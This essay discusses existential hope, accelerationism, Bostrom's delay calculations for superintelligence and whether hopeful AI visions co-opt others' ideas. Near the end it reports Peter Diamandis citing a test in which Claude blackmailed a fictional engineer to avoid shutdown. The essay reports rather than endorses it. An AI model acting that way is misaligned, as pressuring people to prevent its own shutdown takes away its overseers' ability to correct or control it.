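Brendan McCord, who founded two AI start-ups that sold for $400 million, came to a middle position through philosophy. His 2024 essay *Existential Pessimism vs. Accelerationism* calls for a "third way" that is ambitious about technology and aware of its dangers. The essay also introduced the Cosmos Institute, a nonprofit whose founding fellows include Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark.

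McCord thinks existential pessimists go wrong by multiplying a tiny probability of doom by an infinite loss, so that nothing else can matter. This is unfair to people like Daniel Kokotajlo, whose probabilities are not tiny. McCord also says the pessimists' focus on the extreme case blinds them to more ordinary threats, such as isolation, propaganda and the loss of office jobs. That may be true of some researchers, though Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign of it among the public.

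McCord has more in common with the accelerationists. Like them, he believes the future is open and people are responsible for it, values markets, and distrusts plans to remake society from the centre. But he disagrees with them about what progress is for. He argues that even if AI stays a tool, as Andreessen expects, somebody has to decide what is worth doing with it, and that they can't work this out from growth figures.

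McCord fears that people will stop thinking for themselves. Bi interviewed him about this in *The one thing you must never outsource*, beginning with the example of a friend for whom ChatGPT picks better restaurants and shops than he can find on his own. McCord worries about what happens when people hand over larger decisions in the same way.

The New Atlantis' *Ethics Won't Save Us From AI* praises the motive behind such projects but says that they "inevitably fail". McCord offers philosophy and classical liberalism as methods that anybody can use. The article objects that nobody can weigh technology's benefits against its harms without a definite idea of what is good for people, and that some people will reject any such idea. "Inevitably" is too strong, since people with different religions agree on food safety. But the objection does show that McCord's essay commits him to little on any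 particular use of AI.

The five questions give these results for the three most developed proposals:

| Question | Tool AI scenario | Buterin | McCord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the condition named? | Developers build tools instead of agents | Defensive technologies advance first | Technologists seek wisdom about what is good |
| Can it fail? | Yes, since a race to AGI is the default | Yes, since profit may favour other technologies | Yes, but it would be hard to tell |
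| Who must act? | Developers, and whoever sets their incentives | Inventors, funders and governments | Mainly founders and engineers |
| What if they do not? | The race continues | Superintelligence could kill or disempower everyone | People become dependent and narrow-minded |
| Would the speaker accept delay? | Yes, for AGI | Yes, for superintelligence if milder rules fail | No |

McCord's "no" comes from a later essay, in which he called a pause both impossible in an open society and unwise. Andreessen would give the same answer. But McCord isn't a booster, because he thinks AI could make people richer and safer yet leave them worse off as human beings. The five questions don't capture this difference because they test whether someone's optimism is conditional, while McCord mainly disagrees with accelerationists about which outcomes count as good.

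### Where the line blurs

Buterin was relaxed about the distinction between d/acc and accelerationism. In his first essay, he told e/acc supporters that they could see d/acc as a more selective version of their movement. He told effective altruists that it was a new name for something they already believed in, developing protective technologies before dangerous ones. Many people in both camps found the essay reasonable. This was useful for making peace, but it also lets people adopt the d/acc label without changing their views much.

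The Foresight Institute was using the language of acceleration before e/acc existed. In December 2018 it sent its supporters a fundraising letter titled *Accelerating Toward Futures of Existential Hope* (2018). The title now reads like a booster's, but much of the letter does not. Foresight asked for $20,000 for the Existential Hope website and community, and $30,000 for international meetings on AI safety. It wanted to build a group of experts who trusted each other enough to coordinate quickly if they had to. It also wrote of "selectively" advancing beneficial technologies, which is close to what Buterin proposed five years later.

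Foresight was much less careful about those technologies in the letter. It sought another $50,000 for workshops on subjects such as molecular machines, which it hoped would help fight pollution and "heal the planet", and it described a proposal to speed up nanotechnology with AI. It did not mention how nanotechnology might go wrong, even though Eric Drexler, one of Foresight's founders, had warned in 1986 about tiny machines that copy themselves out of control.

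Three days after the letter, the Future of Life Institute published *Planning for existential hope* (2018), its own collection of hopeful thoughts for the new year. Both organisations were using the phrase "existential hope" that week. One contributor to the collection, who had made a series about existential risks, said that a first step towards taking them on was for more people to talk about them, so the hope in this case depended on facing the danger.

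The programme's 2026 newsletter headlines are closer to boosterism. Existential Hope published 12 posts between 13 April and 18 June, including "When aging becomes optional", "When chronic disease becomes curable", "The new science and the future of fertility" and a podcast episode on teaching AI empathy with brain signals. The first two titles use "when" rather than "if", which presents the outcomes as a matter of time.

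The 12 headlines and their subtitles rarely mention conditions, failures or who is responsible. One includes a condition, that solving political polarisation "requires thinking past the next Tuesday". Only the title of Peter Diamandis's podcast episode mentions a technology going wrong: AI behaves like a villain from science fiction because "we trained it that way". It is also the only one that identifies who was responsible. None of the headlines about medicine or brain signals includes a condition, an actor or a failure.

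Editors write headlines to attract readers, and the essays underneath can be more careful. The omissions also matter less in some subjects than in others. A cure for arthritis would do little harm even if nobody had planned for it. The effects of optional ageing could be very different if only the rich could afford it, or if dictators could. An AI that can read brain signals might use them to comfort people or to sell them things.

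### Whose job are the warnings?

Advocates of hopeful visions can reply that a vision is not a risk assessment, and that plenty of other people warn about the risks. Foresight Institute says it has an Existential Hope programme because threats and bad outcomes already get so much attention. *AI Pathways* likewise says AI's risks get plenty of attention, "for good reasons". Moore made a similar case for the original website in 2018, beginning with Douglas Adams's joke that nothing travels faster than light except perhaps bad news.

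Existential-hope advocates are right that warnings about AI are not scarce. McCord estimated that organisations concerned with existential risk accounted for about $1.5 billion of economic activity over ten years, far more than those of any other school of thought about AI he examined. He was arguing against those organisations and drew the categories himself, so the figure is only a rough guide. Polls showing that Americans worry about AI also suggest that they have heard the warnings.

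In other fields, it is normal for one person to present a project's benefits and another to check its risks. An architect's drawing of a new school can show children in the sunshine and leave out the fire risk because an inspector will check the plans before construction starts. People who present hopeful visions of AI have no such guarantee that someone else will check for risks or have the power to stop the work.

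People may also see one of the two kinds of message without the other. The meme prize rewards entries that people would share widely, and such a clip will reach many viewers who never see *AI Pathways* or a report on AI safety.

Even if readers saw both a hopeful article and someone else's warning, the warning could not supply a condition missing from the hopeful article. "Ageing will become optional" is a different claim from "ageing could become optional if governments pay for large trials", and an article about the dangers of AI doesn't turn the first into the second. An optimist can leave the full list of risks to other people, but has to state the condition because it is part of what the optimist believes.

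## Shared images of abundance and expansion into space

An accelerationist could have written most of Existential Hope's headlines about ageing and disease. The accelerationists' manifestos are even closer to the work of the philosophers who first wrote about existential risk. Some critics conclude that both groups want the same future and disagree only about how fast to get there.

### The same pictures in both camps

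The philosopher Nick Bostrom is best known for warning about superintelligence, but he has also written rapturously about the future. *Letter from Utopia* (Bostrom, 2008) is a message to people today from one of their possible future selves, who asks them to defeat ageing and early death, enlarge their minds and learn to feel far more pleasure. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) describes the stars as an unused resource. *The Precipice* (Ord, 2020), a book about existential risk, begins with what humanity could do if it survives. Ord is also one of the two philosophers who defined existential hope.

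| Picture | Bostrom and Ord | Andreessen and the founders of e/acc |
|---|---|---|
| The end of scarcity | Ord: time to "end disease, poverty and injustice forever" | Andreessen: "everyone rich, everything cheap, and everything abundant" |
| The defeat of disease and ageing | Bostrom: "Train your biggest gun on aging, and fire" | Andreessen: medicine is still "in the stone age" |
| New kinds of mind | Bostrom: ways to "move your mind to more durable media" | *Notes on e/acc*: consciousness "transduced to non-biological substrates" |
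| Life in space | Ord: "trillions of years, to explore billions of worlds" | Andreessen: people's descendants "will live in the stars" |
| Unused energy | Bostrom: it is "being flushed down black holes" | *Notes on e/acc*: "most free energy lies outwards" |

The passages about space are almost interchangeable. Bostrom and the founders of e/acc both complain that energy is going unused, although the founders argue from thermodynamics and Bostrom is thinking of the people it could support.

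Andreessen and Bostrom have less in common on abundance. Andreessen mostly means cheap goods and plentiful power. He wants to raise everyone to the energy use of rich countries and then multiply that by 1,000. Bostrom's *Letter from Utopia* hardly mentions goods, and its "immense silos" are full of pleasure. In *Astronomical Waste* he doubts that wealth does much for people whose basic needs are met, since Bill Gates does not seem dramatically happier than many people of modest means. But he thinks extra resources could matter a great deal if they gave people longer lives and greater mental powers.

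They also differ on ageing. Andreessen hopes that AI will prevent many common causes of death, but he doesn't mention ageing in his manifesto. Bostrom's letter-writer calls the body "a deathtrap" and considers any death before the end of the universe premature if the life was good. Existential Hope's headline "When aging becomes optional" is closer to Bostrom's view than to Andreessen's.

Bostrom's letter is both urgent and cautious. Its Utopians feel guilt, which they define as "our knowledge that we could have created Utopia sooner", a sentiment similar to Andreessen's view that preventing a life-saving AI is a form of murder. But unlike Andreessen, the letter-writer also advises people to "go easy on your paradise-engineering" until they know how to do it well, and compares those who rush to moths flying into a flame.

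Unlike Bostrom, Jezos and bayeslord are not worried about unconscious machines. Bostrom has listed the replacement of people by machines that feel nothing as a kind of existential catastrophe. The same galaxy full of machines could appear in both accounts, but Bostrom would judge it partly by whether any of the machines could enjoy being there.

### Torres and the "family dispute"

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, who returned within a week, and journalists described the episode as a fight between effective altruists and accelerationists. Émile Torres, a philosopher who criticises both groups, responded in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* that their visions of the future are "more or less identical". Torres imagined a map of ideologies, five feet square, with effective altruism and accelerationism about an inch apart. AI ethics,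 which studies harms such as biased algorithms and exploited workers, would be about three feet from both.

Torres acknowledges some differences. Accelerationists think AGI carries little or no existential risk, while many effective altruists think it could kill everyone and want governments to regulate it. Verdon wants to maximise energy use, while longtermists, who give great moral weight to people in the distant future, want to maximise value, such as happy experience. Torres calls this a "family dispute" because both sides want an enormous population spread across space, fear stagnation and favour free markets for almost everything, though longtermists exclude AI and a few other dangerous technologies.

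Some of the people on Torres's map would agree. Someone asked on Twitter whether there was a version of e/acc for everything except nuclear weapons, bioweapons, AI in war and authoritarian surveillance. Truthdig recounts that Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) answered that someone with that view was usually called a "doomer".

Torres and the AI researcher Timnit Gebru place both camps in a larger family that they call TESCREAL. The letters stand for seven movements:

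- Transhumanism, which aims to change human beings radically with technology.
- Extropianism, a libertarian form of transhumanism.
- Singularitarianism, which expects technology to advance so fast that it breaks with all earlier history.
- Cosmism, which looks forward to people spreading through space and redesigning galaxies.
- Rationalism, an online community devoted to clearer reasoning, with a long-standing interest in AI.
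- Effective altruism.
- Longtermism.

According to Gebru and Torres, the movements in the TESCREAL bundle share members and ideas, descend partly from twentieth-century eugenics, and started the race to build AGI. Torres treats e/acc as a new variant of the bundle, so the acronym does not need another letter.

Good evidence supports much of the ancestry. Verdon named his company Extropic after a word the Extropians popularized. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who now wants a worldwide ban on advanced AI, founded MIRI under another name to accelerate progress towards artificial intelligence. Giulio Prisco, a cosmist, quotes the founders' notes at length in Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* and writes that he mostly agrees.

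Some left-wing futurists compare the TESCREAL thesis to a conspiracy theory and complain that it lumps them together with libertarian billionaires. Effective altruists can point out that their movement began with a focus on global poverty and that many members have little interest in AI or space. Torres concedes this and directs the criticism mainly at longtermists. A more general objection is that an idea's origins do not show whether it is right. Chemistry, for example, is sound even though it grew partly out of alchemy.

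The label has also become broader. *AI Safety, Explained* (Torres, 2026) reproduces a September 2026 post that defines a TESCREAList as anyone who accepts the Silicon Valley worldview. That definition naturally includes people in Silicon Valley who disagree about almost everything else. Applying the label to both Yudkowsky and Verdon may help explain where their ideas came from, but it doesn't help predict what either will say about a proposed law.

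Torres now goes further and argues that the traditional aim of AI safety is broadly "pro-extinctionist". Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers lost potential as well as extinction, so Torres infers that deciding never to build superintelligence would itself count as a catastrophe. On this reading, an "aligned" AI is one that delivers a utopia of digital posthumans, who would replace people as they now are.

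The inference about Bostrom's definition is fair, because he counts permanent stagnation as a loss. But a person can want AI that doesn't kill anyone without wanting to settle the galaxy. Most Americans want AI kept under human control, and presumably few of them are thinking of digital posthumans. Torres sensibly limits the charge to AI safety as its founders conceived it, since many people who now work in the field have more modest aims.

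Torres's basic disagreement with longtermists is about where humanity should end up. Someone who regards a galaxy populated by posthumans as a disaster has little reason to care whether humanity gets there in ten years or a thousand, so to them the difference between racing to build AI and banning it worldwide may be small. But for anyone who mainly wants to know whether AI will kill them, that difference matters far more than where people might be living in a million years.

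### Ten million years or sixteen months

A vision of a galaxy full of people seems to be an argument for hurrying, and Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* opens with a strong version of it. He estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10 trillion stars. If each could support 10 billion people, every second of delay in settling them would lose more than 10 trillion potential lives. If minds ran on computers instead of in bodies, the loss by his estimate would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

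Then he reverses the conclusion. Settlers who arrive late lose only the time before they arrive, whereas an extinct species loses everything. Suppose the future lasts T years and is equally good throughout. A delay of d years costs a fraction d/T of it. If the delay also cuts the risk of extinction by Δp, it saves a fraction Δp of the whole. The delay is therefore worthwhile whenever:

d < Δp × T

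Bostrom notes that galaxies last for billions of years. If a space civilization could last one billion years, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify delaying colonization by up to 10 million years (0.01 × 1,000,000,000). This is consistent with his figure of "over 10 million years". He advises utilitarians to put safety first, second, third and fourth.

Ord reaches the same conclusion with a slightly different argument. Because the universe is expanding, some galaxies move permanently out of reach each year, but Ord puts the annual loss at only about one part in five billion. At that rate, reducing extinction risk by one percentage point would justify about 50 million years of delay, so the loss does not call for a "grand strategy of haste".

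These huge numbers depend on assuming that people who might never exist count as much as people who already do, and that a good life in the far future matters about as much as one today. Bostrom says his conclusion holds with some discounting of the future, but it doesn't hold with much. If each year counted for 1% less than the year before, cutting risk by one percentage point would be worth only about one year of delay.

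*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) counts only people alive today, and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. About 62 million people die each year. The world has about 8.2 billion people, so one percentage point of extinction risk represents 82 million lives. If a successful AI would end all deaths, lowering the risk by one point would justify a delay of about 16 months (82 million divided by 62 million a year).

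| | Everyone who could ever live | People alive today |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a year's delay | One billionth of the future | About one person in 130 |
| Delay worth accepting for one point less risk | 10 million years | 16 months |

Both columns use the same formula and differ only in the annual loss. The limits are slightly too strict, because a delay causes no loss in the cases where AI would have killed everyone anyway. For someone who puts the chance of that at 50%, both limits roughly double.

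Assuming that AI would end all deaths favors the accelerationists. If it prevented only half of them, the 16 months would become 32. But Bostrom's model gives a shorter limit of about five months, because he assumes that a fortieth of the population dies each year, which gives the average person 40 more years to live. The actual share is now below 1%, so 16 months is the better estimate for short delays.

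Bostrom's simplest model in the 2026 paper compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that people would live 40 more years without it and about 1,400 more with it, because superintelligence would keep their death rate as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. If launching has probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, so x must be below about 97%.

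This extraordinary result depends on there being no other choice. Most people who fear AI want to wait until it is safer, and Bostrom also provides a formula for how long to wait. If researchers reduced the risk by 10% a year, his basic model would recommend the following:

| Risk if launched today | Best delay |
|---|---|
| 5% | None |
| 20% | About eight months |
| 50% | A little over nine years |

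The last row is close to the ten-year slowdown in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, even though the model gives no weight to future generations. So people who count only the living can still want a long pause if they think the danger is high enough and that researchers can reduce it at a steady rate. A long pause would be unnecessary if researchers reduced the danger much faster, and usually pointless if they reduced it much more slowly.

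Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers have the finished system to study, so he suggests moving quickly until then and pausing for some months or a few years before releasing it widely. He also lists ways a pause could go wrong, including secret projects, a shift to military development and a control system that becomes totalitarian, a risk Verdon also fears. He says his models do not support any particular policy on their own. In a note to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he left out the effect on future generations and might never analyse it.

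The same philosopher, with much the same future in mind, has written both the best-known argument for putting safety before speed and one of the more careful arguments for speed. He had already explained in 2003 that anyone who cares only about existing people must weigh the risk of extinction against the risk that those people die of old age first, so he had not simply changed sides.

Accelerationists' hopes for space weaken their case for speed. Andreessen's argument that delay will cause deaths is about people alive now, and it does favour speed if AI is fairly safe. But he and Verdon also appeal to a future in which life spreads through space, and on that timescale a few years hardly matter. Truthdig reports that Verdon has put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AGI at "zero or near zero". Even a near-zero risk can justify delay, because over a future of a billion years,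 a ten-year delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than one in 100 million.

Accelerationists can escape this by arguing that delay makes extinction more likely. Verdon thinks stagnation is more dangerous than growth and that slowing AI down would require a tyranny. William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, has also warned that technological stagnation could raise the risk of extinction. If a pause on AI would have this effect, Δp is negative and both columns of the table favour speed. A safety advocate would reply that spending a few years testing AI is not stagnation. Two people can disagree about what a pause would do even if they hope for the same future in space.

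Shared images are good evidence of shared reading and tastes, and they help explain why the same people can be comfortable in both camps, but they are very poor evidence of a shared policy. Yudkowsky is perhaps the clearest case, since he founded an institute to speed AI up and now wants to ban it. Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares still seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

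### Who owns the abundance, and who agreed to the expansion?

Critics object more convincingly that both sets of texts describe wealth and the settlement of the galaxy without addressing who will own the wealth or who wants to settle the galaxy. Grba thinks it suspicious to assume that technology companies would give up or share their privileges for the good of all humanity, given how they behave now. Bostrom's letter-writer won't advise on politics, despite admitting that it may be "decisive". In the 2026 paper, Bostrom sets aside the question of whether some countries or companies would gain more than others from superintelligence.

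That omission affects his results. Bostrom lets readers treat the risk of doom as the expected share of humanity that dies. One reader pointed out that his simplest model would then justify a deal in which AI kills 97% of people and gives the remaining 3% lives of 1,400 years, because average life expectancy would rise slightly, from 40 years to 42. Most people would consider the deal monstrous for reasons that average life expectancy doesn't measure.

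Andreessen addresses ownership by citing an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the creators of a technology keep about 2% of the value it produces, while the other 98% goes to everyone else. He argues that this makes innovation philanthropic by a ratio of 50 to 1.

The estimate is a serious answer to people who think inventors keep most of the gains, but it describes a past in which competitors copied most inventions and drove prices down, and most customers had wages to spend. A company that owned the only superintelligence might face no competitors for some time. Cheap goods would also comfort people less if nobody needed their work. Andreessen would keep a welfare system for the vulnerable, but he rejects a universal basic income because he thinks it would turn people into "zoo animals". If he is wrong about jobs, he has little to offer people whose work is no longer needed.

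The objection about consent first arises over expansion into space. In The Conversation, a critic of Andreessen's manifesto compared his hopes for such expansion to the European conquest of the Americas, which also depended on new technology. The critic added that industrial progress relied on cheap labour and markets in poorer countries. The comparison with conquest is weak in one respect, because space has no known inhabitants, although Bostrom mentions in a footnote that other civilisations may have reached the more distant regions first.

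People on Earth would bear the costs and risks of building AI, and most have had no say in it. Bucar (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley's Vision of the AI Future Should Worry You*, argues that technology leaders' beliefs about humanity's ultimate future are shaping AI behind closed doors. Schuster and Woods, in *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, see no obligation to prioritize becoming posthuman over improving how people live together now. They want decisions about catastrophic risks to rest on collective choice and consent across the planet, possibly through some kind of planetary government. They admit that no one has yet invented the institutions for this. Verdon would regard a planetary government as the worst outcome.

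Consent would be hard to get even with good institutions, because people's interests conflict. Bostrom points out that old, sick and poor people have the most to gain from an early launch and the least to lose, whereas young, comfortable people have less reason to hurry. He sees this as a reason to move faster, on the principle that the worst-off should come first. But he uses a model to infer what the worst-off would want, and nobody has asked them. He acknowledges that many old people might prefer a later date for their grandchildren's sake, but thinks young people's concern for their parents could cancel this out.

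Some hopeful visions address ownership. In Foresight's Tool AI scenario, public funds pay dividends to citizens. Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, which several technology billionaires admire, depict a society without money. Bostrom's working paper *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, listed on Longterm Wiki, proposes letting investors around the world own part of the companies that build AGI. People with no savings would gain little from this unless somebody, such as a public fund, bought shares on their behalf.

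Fewer visions deal with consent. Ord has gone furthest, with his proposal for a Long Reflection. According to SuperSummary's *The Precipice*, a study guide to his book, humanity would first make itself safe from existential risks, then take time to consider what it ultimately wants, and only then try to achieve it. People could presumably decide to stay on Earth before any expansion began. The plan does not settle who would take part or what would happen to a group that refused to wait.

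How long people could spend on such a decision depends on which calculation they accept. A century of discussion would take up one ten-millionth of a billion-year future, so Bostrom's 2003 argument allows plenty of time for it. If only people now living matter and AI really could end all deaths, each year of discussion would mean 62 million preventable deaths, mostly of people who were old or ill.

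## What counts as co-optation, and where it has happened

Accelerationists and advocates of existential hope may both imagine cures for diseases and a heavily populated galaxy simply because they grew up reading the same books. Co-optation is a more serious charge, because it means one side took something from the other and dropped the purpose behind it. Sociologists have studied co-optation since the 1940s, mainly in government agencies and protest movements, and their definitions make the charge easier to test.

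### Selznick's and Gamson's definitions

In *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), the sociologist Philip Selznick studied the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and sold electricity in a poor part of the American South. Powerful farming organisations could have blocked its work, so the agency let them help run its agricultural programme. Selznick called this co-optation. An organisation co-opts outsiders when it brings them into its leadership or policy-making to remove a threat to its stability or survival.

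Sometimes the outsiders get seats and titles but little power, which Selznick called formal co-optation. In informal co-optation, they get real but unannounced influence. The farming organisations had real influence, and their pressure led the agency to buy less land around its reservoirs for public use. An organisation can therefore lose some of its own aims by co-opting others. *Power Relations across Organizations and Fields* (2021) takes a more negative lesson from Selznick, calling co-optation a "pernicious method" by which leaders invite others to share power while trying to keep it.

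In *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), William Gamson studied co-optation from the outsiders' side by examining 53 American protest groups active between 1800 and 1945. He asked whether each group's opponents came to accept it as a legitimate representative, and whether the people it spoke for gained new advantages.

| | New advantages | No new advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents accept the group | Full response | Co-optation |
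| Opponents do not accept the group | Pre-emption | Collapse |

People who warned about AI came close to being co-opted in 2023. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed that May's statement on the risk of extinction, but none of them adopted the pause in training that FLI had asked for in March. The people giving the warnings had won acceptance but not their main demand, at least until October, when an executive order placed some duties on developers. The executives may have been sincere, but Gamson's test covers only what a group gets.

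Co-optation can also damage a group's reputation. *Non-Cooptation as Strategy* (Holdo and Bengtsson) explains that people who work with an elite and gain nothing no longer look credible or independent, and so become politically irrelevant. But working with an elite does not always end this way. *Power Games* (Holdo 2020) contrasts co-optation with "conditional cooperation", which gives the elite legitimacy that co-optation can't. A movement can use that legitimacy to bargain.

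### Four conditions

Selznick and Gamson wrote about people who join an organisation or negotiate with it. Most complaints about hopeful visions concern words and pictures, which anyone can borrow without asking. To show that a borrowing of this kind is co-optation, a critic needs evidence of four things:

1. The borrowed item came first.
2. The borrower knew about it.
3. The borrower dropped the demand that originally came with it.
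4. The borrower gained from its good name.

A critic can usually prove the first condition with dates, and may be able to prove the second with a citation or an obvious allusion. The fourth is the hardest to prove, since the critic has to find people who gave the borrower money, support or the benefit of the doubt because of the association.

Several innocent explanations for a shared item fail at least one condition for co-optation. With common ancestry, both sides took the item from somebody else, as both camps probably did with the idea of settling space. With independent convergence, the later side did not know about the earlier one. In an open alliance, the partners agree to share something and neither has to give up its demand. A parodist usually meets the first three conditions but gains by mocking the original, not from its good name.

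Conditional optimism may be a case of convergence. The investor Peter Thiel wrote in *Zero to One* (2014) that a "definite" optimist plans and works for a better future, while an "indefinite" one expects to profit from the future without designing it. The New Atlantis uses this distinction to explain what went wrong in Silicon Valley in the 2010s. Thiel's distinction is close to the one Paul Romer drew in 2016 between treehouses and presents. Romer reached his version through the economics of growth, so he need not have borrowed it.

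### "Effective", "accelerationism" and "alignment"

Effective altruists had used their name for about a decade when Beff Jezos announced effective accelerationism in May 2022. Jezos plainly knew this, since the name is a parody of theirs. He also dropped their demand that people use evidence to do the most good for others. So the word "effective" meets the first three conditions.

e/acc fails the fourth test. In the announcement, Jezos called it a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere", and several readers asked what it was. Nobody would have joined thinking it was a branch of effective altruism. The name is a parody, since e/acc attracted people by attacking effective altruists.

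The other half of the name, "accelerationism", has a longer history. When e/acc appeared, the political scientist Samo Burja complained that accelerationism had become "just a buzzword". *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* (Boucher and McAvan, 2026) traces the idea to the philosopher Nick Land, who in the 1990s described capitalism as a machine escaping human control. Left-wing accelerationists later wanted a movement to take over the same technologies and direct them towards a fairer society. People online were writing "l/acc" and "r/acc" for the left and right versions some years before e/acc.

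e/acc kept the word and the slash but not the left's demand for popular control. This could be co-optation if the left's good name had helped e/acc, but that is unlikely. The venture capitalists who added "e/acc" to their profiles were hardly looking for a connection with Marxist theory. Land's influence is better described as inheritance, because he too welcomed a process that nobody controls.

"Alignment" is a more plausible candidate. The e/acc co-founder bayeslord said he did not want to see "a single tweet" claiming that e/acc opposed work on it. He called this work valuable "reliability engineering", and said he wanted "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose". Bayeslord knew that alignment researchers had used the word first. Many of them also want developers to wait until alignment works, whereas "reliability engineering" sounds more like safety checks on a product that will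 be released anyway.

Reassurance of this kind would have been useful to e/acc. In March 2023 the musician Grimes told its founders that they were "freaking people out" and prompting calls for government regulation. But it is not clear that bayeslord's message reassured anyone, and he may have meant it, since a person can believe both that alignment is worth doing and that it will be fairly easy.

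### The Culture without its politics

The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks set his Culture novels in a galaxy-wide society with no money, no poverty and almost no laws. Superintelligent machines called Minds run it, and its human citizens play, travel and change their bodies as they like. Banks was a socialist who disliked the very rich. He died in 2013, before he became the favourite science-fiction writer of some of the world's richest people.

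Boucher and McAvan, who teach literature at Deakin University in Australia, collect examples of this enthusiasm. Elon Musk has called himself a "utopian anarchist" of the kind Banks described, and his family office is named Excession, after one of the novels. Jeff Bezos called Banks "a huge personal favourite" when Amazon was trying to adapt the books for television. Mark Zuckerberg chose *The Player of Games* for his reading club in 2015. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, considers the books the best picture of life after AGI.

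This is good evidence of admiration, although it contains some slips. SpaceX named landing platforms at sea after spaceships in *The Player of Games*, whereas Boucher and McAvan say that Musk named two rockets after spaceships in *Excession*. Their abstract also lists Sam Altman among the declared fans, but in the article they say only that commentators associate OpenAI's vision with the novels.

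Boucher and McAvan argue that these readers miss the irony, and that Banks wrote about a utopia and its dark side at once. He described the status of people in the Culture as "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". Its secret service, Special Circumstances, does wicked things for good ends. In *The Player of Games*, the Minds manipulate a man into a contest that decides who rules a cruel empire, and the empire collapses when its emperor dies. A reader who misses the irony could conclude that clever people are justified in manipulating everyone else if the result is good enough.

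According to Boucher and McAvan, this is why the novels appeal to the owners of AI companies, who expect AI to cheapen office work and disrupt society before it brings abundance. A story in which superior minds cause harm for everyone's eventual benefit makes the years of disruption seem worthwhile. Boucher and McAvan regard Banks's work as a ready-made, prestigious picture that people can use to justify what they already want to do. They do not think the billionaires are trying to make the novels come true.

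This case easily meets the first two of the four conditions. It mostly meets the third too, because the Culture is a society without owners, which is an odd ideal for people who own as much as Musk and Bezos, and neither is campaigning to abolish private companies. But Hassabis is right to find in the novels a hopeful account of life with powerful machines, since Boucher and McAvan accept that Banks clearly preferred the Culture to its enemies.

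The case is weakest on the fourth condition. Boucher and McAvan quote executives who praise the novels, but none who uses them to defend job losses or government by an elite. Dario Amodei, another admirer, cites the Culture in support of democracy and the rule of law, which is nearly the opposite. Boucher and McAvan also call this kind of utopian talk "a discourse of the elite speaking to itself". If so, it can't do much for the billionaires' standing with the public, though it might ease their consciences or help them recruit engineers who love the same books.

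Their boldest suggestion is that Musk sees himself as the Excession, a mysterious object far beyond ordinary morality, and the American president as a "useful idiot". They infer this from the name of his family office, which is too little evidence. Musk is also not a typical accelerationist, since he signed FLI's letter asking for a pause. The Culture case is therefore more about AI's owners in general than about e/acc, and it shows selective reading with no demonstrated benefit to the owners.

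### "Techno-optimist" before and after Andreessen

Before October 2023, calling someone a "techno-optimist" described their opinion and didn't imply that they belonged to a movement. Environmental writers had long used "technological optimism" for a faith in technology that they distrusted, and John Danaher used "techno-optimism" in 2022 for a range of views, most of them milder than Andreessen's.

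Andreessen's manifesto turned techno-optimism from an opinion into a movement that people could join. When Horowitz and Andreessen answered listeners' questions about it on 25 October, a16z hoped the audience would "join us in this Techno-Optimist movement". People with milder views, such as Noah Smith, then had to explain their own positions. Vitalik Buterin called his reply "My techno-optimism", presumably to distinguish his view from Andreessen's.

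Andreessen took the existing word "techno-optimist", almost certainly knowing that others used it, and gained a friendly name for a programme of deregulation. But no group had owned the word or attached a demand to it, so the third condition does not apply. Danaher had concluded that technology needs good institutions, but he was not leading a campaign. Taking over a shared word can still be a nuisance, because moderates who call themselves techno-optimists may now have to explain that they don't support the manifesto.

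### Peter Diamandis on the Existential Hope podcast

On 18 June 2026, Existential Hope posted a podcast episode with Peter Diamandis of XPRIZE. According to Foresight Institute's *Peter Diamandis on How AI learned to be a villain from Hollywood*, he argued that AI systems learn how to behave from dystopian science fiction. His main example was Anthropic's model Claude, which, in a test, blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. He said that researchers had traced the behaviour to the model's training data, and that optimistic stories would give AI a different future to learn from.

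He also argued that science fiction has always shaped inventions, from the submarine to the smartphone, and that people in the United States and Europe are gloomier about technology than the data justify. His remedy is a $3.5 million film prize, which Google is backing (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

Diamandis's argument about training data leaves out a simpler remedy. If old stories taught Claude to blackmail people, its developers could change its training data or train it further until it stopped. New films would only slowly offset a century of stories about killer robots. Diamandis gives the job to film-makers and asks little of the companies.

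Foresight's Allison Duettmann and Beatrice Erkers host The Existential Hope Podcast. The chapter list for the episode *AI learned to be a villain from Hollywood* includes one hard question, about what Diamandis would measure in ten years to know that the prize had worked. Another chapter covers what is overhyped. But none of the 17 chapter titles refers to Google, Diamandis's investments or how optimism might mislead people.

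Other guests' chapter lists include more critical topics. Taylor Dee Hawkins, who campaigns for long-term government, discussed when long-term thinking goes wrong and the sharpest criticisms of her own work. Thorsten Zander, who develops devices that read brain signals, discussed how social networks could use these devices to manipulate people. In May, Jaron Lanier called "artificial intelligence" a marketing term. Chapter titles are only a rough guide, and the hosts may have pressed Diamandis harder than his suggest. If they didn't, he faced less criticism than Hawkins did.

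Diamandis's appearance was not co-optation, although he has an interest in AI's reputation. According to LEADERS, he co-founded two venture funds of more than $500 million each, one of which focuses on AI. But he had been promoting abundance long before the podcast existed, so he did not borrow the message from Foresight. Foresight also got what it wanted, a well-known guest and a large contest for hopeful stories. It invited listeners planning to enter the contest to write in for help from its scientists.

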